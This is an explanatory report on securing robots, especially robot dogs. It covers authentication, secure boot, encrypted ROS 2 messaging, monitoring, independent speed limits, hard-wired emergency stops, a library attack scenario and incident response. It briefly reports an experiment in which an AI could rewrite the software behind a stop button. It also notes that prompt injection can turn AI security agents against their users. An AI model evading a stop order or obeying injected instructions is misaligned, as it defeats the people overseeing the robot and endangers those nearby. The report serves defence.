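A robot can check commands using a key it shares with the operator's app. The app calculates a short code from the command and the key, and the robot repeats the calculation and rejects any command whose code doesn't match. Each command also needs a counter or a time stamp, because an attacker could otherwise record a valid command and send it again. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the HOBOT window cleaner had neither protection. It obeyed identical commands repeatedly, and its only check was a one-byte checksum that anyone can calculate.

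Authentication can't stop someone who has stolen a guard's unlocked tablet, or a guard who misuses his own login. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a signature on a mission shows who approved it and that nobody has changed it, but not that the mission is safe. If the operator signs a mission that lets the robot go anywhere, the signature gives little protection.

Encrypting the operator's link adds about 1 to 3 milliseconds per message, according to Sabouri, which is usually acceptable. Setting up a new encrypted connection takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, which could be too long for a robot dog that loses its link halfway up a staircase. The maker can reduce this to under 10 milliseconds by letting the robot resume its previous session.

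### Secure boot and signed updates

The signature on an update proves that the software came from the maker. Secure boot performs a similar check every time the robot starts. A small, unalterable program built into the processor verifies the signature of the next program before running it. That program verifies the one after it, and so on until the robot is running. If a signature doesn't match, the robot doesn't start or loads a clean copy.

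Secure boot would block the hidden start-up program that Makris described after UniPwn, provided its checks cover everything that starts automatically. The checks often don't cover stored data. The Go2's button routines were data that the robot later ran as code, so secure boot might not have detected an altered routine. The motors' firmware also needs a separate check.

Secure boot and signed updates also can't protect software that is genuine but flawed. A restart may remove an intruder, but he can return through the same flaw until the maker fixes it. These defences don't help either if someone steals the maker's signing key or orders the maker to use it.

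Buyers should ask whether updates are signed, because some makers use only a checksum, as Hypershell did for its exoskeleton. A checksum detects accidental damage during a download, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new one.

### Encrypted ROS 2 messages

SROS2 is a set of tools for turning on the security features built into DDS. The operator gives each program on the robot a certificate and a signed list of the messages it may send and receive. In strict mode, a stranger's laptop on the robot's network can't send the robot a false route, because it has no valid certificate.

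Dorzhiev says ROS 2 commonly runs without this protection. Sabouri thinks the main obstacle is the work of issuing certificates, writing permissions and replacing old keys, rather than the technology. Small laboratories tend to postpone this work indefinitely.

SROS2 also slows messages down. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found that SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some cases on a wired network. A VPN, which encrypts all traffic between two computers, was faster in most cases. The delay from encryption grew with message size, so it would affect camera images more than short movement commands.

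For small messages, even a doubled delay may not matter. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured delays of 40 to 60 microseconds for small DDS messages on a single old computer. Twice that is about a tenth of a millisecond, while a robot dog corrects its balance every 1 to 10 milliseconds. The slowest messages are a bigger concern. In the same tests, the longest delays between two computers were around 3.5 milliseconds. If protection doubled those as well, they would reach about 7 milliseconds, longer than the fastest balance cycles. A maker should therefore measure both the average and the longest delays on the actual robot.

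SROS2 has design flaws too. Mayoral-Vilches, who helped develop it, and his colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found weaknesses in its architecture. They also cite a supply-chain attack that stole SROS2's keys and could compromise control of a self-driving vehicle. According to Gong and colleagues, the attack used a tampered SROS2 package. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed that SROS2 doesn't help once an attacker has compromised software on the robot. The best detector they tested flagged only 13% of attacks.

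The official *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* advises that trusted programs shouldn't trust untrusted ones, such as an object tracker from another company. SROS2 can help enforce this by giving the tracker permission to receive the camera images it needs but not to send movement commands.

### Network segmentation

Network segmentation is the one control that an owner can usually add without the maker's help. A firewall puts the robots on their own network and allows only listed connections, such as those from the guard's tablet to the robot and from the robot to the update server. Segmentation is therefore the best temporary protection for a robot with a known flaw that has no fix yet.

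A firewall can block only traffic that passes through it, and Bluetooth traffic doesn't. The Hookii lawnmower also had a 4G modem, whose connection the owner's network controls couldn't block. An owner can remove the SIM card from such a robot, though this may also stop its updates. Permitted connections are also a risk. Someone who takes over the maker's server can use the update connection, and a guard who browses the web on the robot's tablet may bring malware onto the separate network.

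### Monitoring for intrusions

Intrusion detection looks for signs that another control has failed. Its reported accuracy is often impressive:

- RIDPS, a detector for ROS 2, reached 97.1% accuracy with 1.8% false alarms, according to Sabouri.
- A neural network tested on a US Army ground vehicle reached 99%, as SecurityWeek reported. It looks mainly for attackers who intercept messages between the robot's parts.
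- In an experiment cited by *Securing Swarms* (2025), a detector recognised attempts to flood a simulated robot with messages with 97% accuracy after learning from labelled examples. One that learned without labels reached only 64%.

The last result is the most relevant to new attacks, which have no labelled examples yet. Sabouri adds that no training data exist for robot dogs, whose messages change with their gait and the terrain, so these figures may not apply to them.

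Even a false-alarm rate of 1.8% may be too high. If a detector checked a robot's traffic once a minute, it would raise about 26 false alarms a day (1,440 × 0.018). A robot that sat down at every alarm would be useless, so RIDPS responds in stages, starting with a log entry and taking stronger action only if needed.

RIPS, a separate system with a similar name, uses rules instead of learned patterns to prevent intrusions. An administrator specifies, for example, which programs may receive video or choose a destination. If a program breaks a rule, RIPS can switch off the camera, keep the robot out of part of the building or stop it. By default, only a person can lift these restrictions.

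RIPS's developers tested it against three attacks on a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot. When a program without permission tried to steer the robot into a restricted area, RIPS reacted after 0.83 seconds on average. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot could travel about 1.25 metres in that time, so RIPS is fast enough to protect a room but not a person standing beside the robot.

RIPS reacted to a malicious message in 0.15 seconds on average when it watched one channel, but in 3.8 seconds when it watched nearly all of them. Some very slow runs raised the second average, and half the runs took less than 1.1 seconds. The developers wrote a rule for each attack and repeated each test ten times, so the results don't show how often RIPS would detect unfamiliar attacks. RIPS also requires SROS2 in strict mode, which most owners don't use.

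Simple checks can also help. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found an outside client that had been connected to Hookii's server for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes. The client may have had a legitimate purpose, but a weekly check of the longest connections would have prompted someone to ask about it.

### Limits outside the AI model

The defences described earlier against deceptive signs and backdoored models all miss some attacks, so a robot also needs limits that its AI can't change. Surve and colleagues call for hard limits at the control level and automatic recovery.

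The most reliable place for such limits is a separate safety controller, a small computer with its own software and preferably its own sensors. The main computer requests a movement, and the safety controller allows it, slows it down or cuts power to the motors. The safety controller shouldn't accept changes over the network, and it needs its own password instead of the factory one, as the MiR robots showed.

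A speed limit is simple and very effective, because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. A 50 kg robot dog has 225 joules of kinetic energy at 3 metres per second but only 25 joules at 1 metre per second.

The limit can also depend on the distance to the nearest person. Sabouri describes a mathematical method for this, called a control barrier function. The engineer defines a safety margin h, which must never become negative, and the controller allows only movements that satisfy

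rate of change of h + α × h ≥ 0

where α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. Suppose it must stay 0.5 metres from people, so that h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres. If the robot walks straight towards someone who is standing still, h shrinks at the robot's speed v, and the rule becomes v ≤ α × (d − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, the robot may walk at 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away, at 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and not at all at 0.5 metres. If the planner requests 3 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, the controller reduces this to 0.5. It makes no difference whether the request came from a guard, a confused AI or an intruder.

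The calculation depends on an accurate distance measurement, which an attacker may be able to falsify. A defence called CARLO checks whether the objects in a LiDAR scan block the view behind them as real ones would. It reduced the success rate of false laser signals from 80% to 2.3% on data from cars, according to Sabouri, but nobody has validated it on robot dogs. A strict speed limit could also cause a fall if the robot has to step quickly to regain its balance.

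Zone limits have a similar weakness, because they depend on the robot locating itself correctly. A locked door or a gate at the top of the stairs will stop most robot dogs that have no arm, even if their location data is wrong.

Another defence limits the harm from delayed commands by restricting how much energy they can add to the robot's movement. It kept a remotely controlled robot dog stable with delays of up to 500 milliseconds. Sabouri knows of no other defence in his survey that researchers have tested on a real, remotely controlled robot dog. However, this defence can make the robot feel sluggish, and an attacker who falsifies the energy values may be able to defeat it.

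### Why a stop button in the app may fail

When a guard presses "stop" in an app, the order travels by radio to the robot's main computer, which passes it to the motion software. An intruder with root access to that computer can discard the order and send back a false confirmation, so the app shows that the robot has stopped while the robot keeps walking. Encrypting the order doesn't help, because the intruder controls the computer that decrypts it. In Palisade Research's experiment, the AI didn't need to intercept anything, because it could rewrite the software behind the button.

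Regular check-ins like Spot's help if the connection fails, but an intruder who controls the computer that receives them could fake them.

A hard-wired emergency stop avoids this problem because the switch cuts the motors' power, or the signal that enables them, without relying on software. If the robot is too dangerous to approach, the guard can use a separate radio transmitter whose receiver is wired to the same circuit. The receiver should also stop the robot when it loses the transmitter's signal, although this would let anyone with a jammer interrupt a patrol.

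Cutting the power makes a legged robot collapse, so a two-stage stop is usually better. The robot starts to crouch, and a hardware timer cuts the power a second or two later, whether or not the crouch is complete. The timer has to be independent of the software that performs the crouch, because an intruder may control that software. On a staircase, even a two-stage stop may end in a fall. Sabouri therefore recommends that a robot's response to a lost connection depend on the terrain and the position of its legs. But an intruder may control that response too, so the safest precaution is to keep people off the stairs while a robot is using them.

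### A robot dog in a public library

Suppose that a 50 kg robot dog patrols a library and accepts commands without a login from anyone on the visitors' Wi-Fi. It also has a flaw that lets anyone who can send it commands gain root access. The library owns a second robot of the same model, and the only stop button is in the app. An attacker could take these steps:

1. Join the visitors' Wi-Fi.
2. Steer the robot and watch its video.
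3. Use the flaw to gain root access.
4. Install a program that survives a restart.
5. Take over the second robot.
6. Drive a robot into a visitor and ignore the stop order.

The table adds one control at a time and keeps the earlier ones in place.

| Control added | What it blocks | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network for the robots | Step 1 | Steps 2 to 6, for someone who gets in by Bluetooth or through the guard's tablet |
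| Login and authenticated commands | Steps 2 and 3, for anyone without a login | Steps 2 to 6 with a stolen login, or through a flaw that needs no login |
| Unique key for each robot | Step 5, if the attacker has only the first robot's key | Step 5, if he can repeat the whole attack on the second robot |
| Secure boot and signed updates | Step 4, if the checks cover every program that starts | Root access until a restart, and again afterwards if the flaw is still there |
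| SROS2 in strict mode | False messages from another computer on the robots' network | Messages sent with keys stolen through root access |
| Intrusion monitoring | Nothing for certain, but it may cut any step short | Anything that happens before it reacts |
| Independent speed and zone limits | A fast collision in step 6 | A slow collision, and spying |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | Further movement, once someone presses it | Harm before then, and spying while the computer has power |

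The separate network and the login make the biggest difference, because without them any visitor could carry out the attack. If the maker doesn't offer a login, the library can still create a separate network and switch off Bluetooth, but it should probably use the robots only when the building is closed.

The speed limit and the hard-wired stop work no matter how the attacker got in. But none of the controls would reliably stop a guard with a valid login from slowly walking the robot into a reading room to film someone. The library would need supervision and access logs to address this misuse.

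### Responding to a suspected takeover

If the robot leaves its route and stops responding to the guard, his first task is to protect people by moving everyone away and using the hard-wired stop, if possible while the robot is on level ground. He should look at the robot itself to check that it has stopped, because an intruder may control what the tablet shows.

Next, the staff isolate the robot by blocking it on the Wi-Fi network, removing any SIM card and keeping it out of Bluetooth range of other robots. Disconnecting a robot that is still moving can be dangerous, because some robots are designed to walk back to their starting point when they lose the connection. But if nobody can reach the robot, blocking it on the Wi-Fi network may be the only way to cut off the attacker.

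The staff then preserve the evidence. Switching off the main computer erases its working memory, which may contain the only trace of the intruder's program. If the emergency stop cuts power only to the motors, a specialist can copy the memory first. If it also switches off the computer, the memory is lost, but safety comes first. The staff should also copy the robot's storage before anyone reinstalls the software, and save the logs from the firewall, the tablet and the vendor cloud. These are often more trustworthy than the robot's own logs, which an intruder with root access could have changed.

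Chepuri and Srivastava's system reveals changes to old log entries. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an entry breaks the chain. An intruder could still delete the whole log or recalculate every later fingerprint, so the robot should regularly send the latest fingerprint to another computer.

The staff use a computer that the attacker can't have reached to replace every credential the robot held or used. These include Wi-Fi passwords, operator accounts and the robot's own keys, which may be replaceable only by the maker. If the maker can't replace them, a clean reinstallation isn't enough, because the attacker can log in again with the old keys.

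Finally, the staff check the rest of the fleet, starting with robots that share the first one's model, software version or network. They compare each robot's software with a clean copy from the maker and search its logs for the same unusual connections. Robots with the same unfixed flaw should stay out of service even if they show no sign of an intrusion. The first robot can return to service once the staff know how the attacker got in, have closed that route and tested the robot in an enclosed area.

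### Does defence need AI?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that only AI can keep up with AI-driven attacks. Their agent found 38 flaws in three robots in about seven hours, far faster than most makers can repair them. They propose AI systems that learn a robot's normal behaviour, write and install fixes while it is in use, and share warnings across a fleet.

They also criticise the Robot Immune System, their own company's product, as too static and rule-dependent to counter such attacks. Yet the company, Alias Robotics, advertises it as using "bio-inspired AI" to adapt to new threats. The criticism helps to sell a future product, and the advertising the current one, so neither is independent evidence that AI protects robots.

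The company's research on AI defence has produced mixed results. In hacking contests between AI agents, defenders fixed flaws 54.3% of the time, while attackers got in 28.3% of the time. These figures measure different tasks, so they don't show that defenders are twice as good. The defenders' advantage also disappeared under operational constraints. Such constraints are especially strict for robots, because a faulty fix could make a robot fall on someone.

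The robot study provides the strongest evidence against giving priority to AI. All three machines had basic authentication flaws, and encryption was switched off in the Hookii mower's settings. The researchers suggest that a defensive AI agent could switch on the encryption, replace the built-in passwords and close an exposed maintenance service, but the maker could have done all of this without AI before selling the mower.

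An AI defender that can change a robot's software is also a new target. Alias Robotics has shown that attackers can use prompt injection to turn AI security tools against their users. An attacker who fools an agent that can install updates across a fleet may gain more than by exploiting any of the flaws the agent was meant to fix.

Still, basic controls may not be enough against the best AI models of late 2026. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's models broke into a hardened network that nobody was defending. The servers that manage robot fleets could face similar attacks. An AI that monitors these servers around the clock could help defend them. Makers can also use AI to look for flaws before they release a robot. On the robot itself, an AI defender should be able to raise an alarm or request a safe stop, but a person should test and approve any change to the software.
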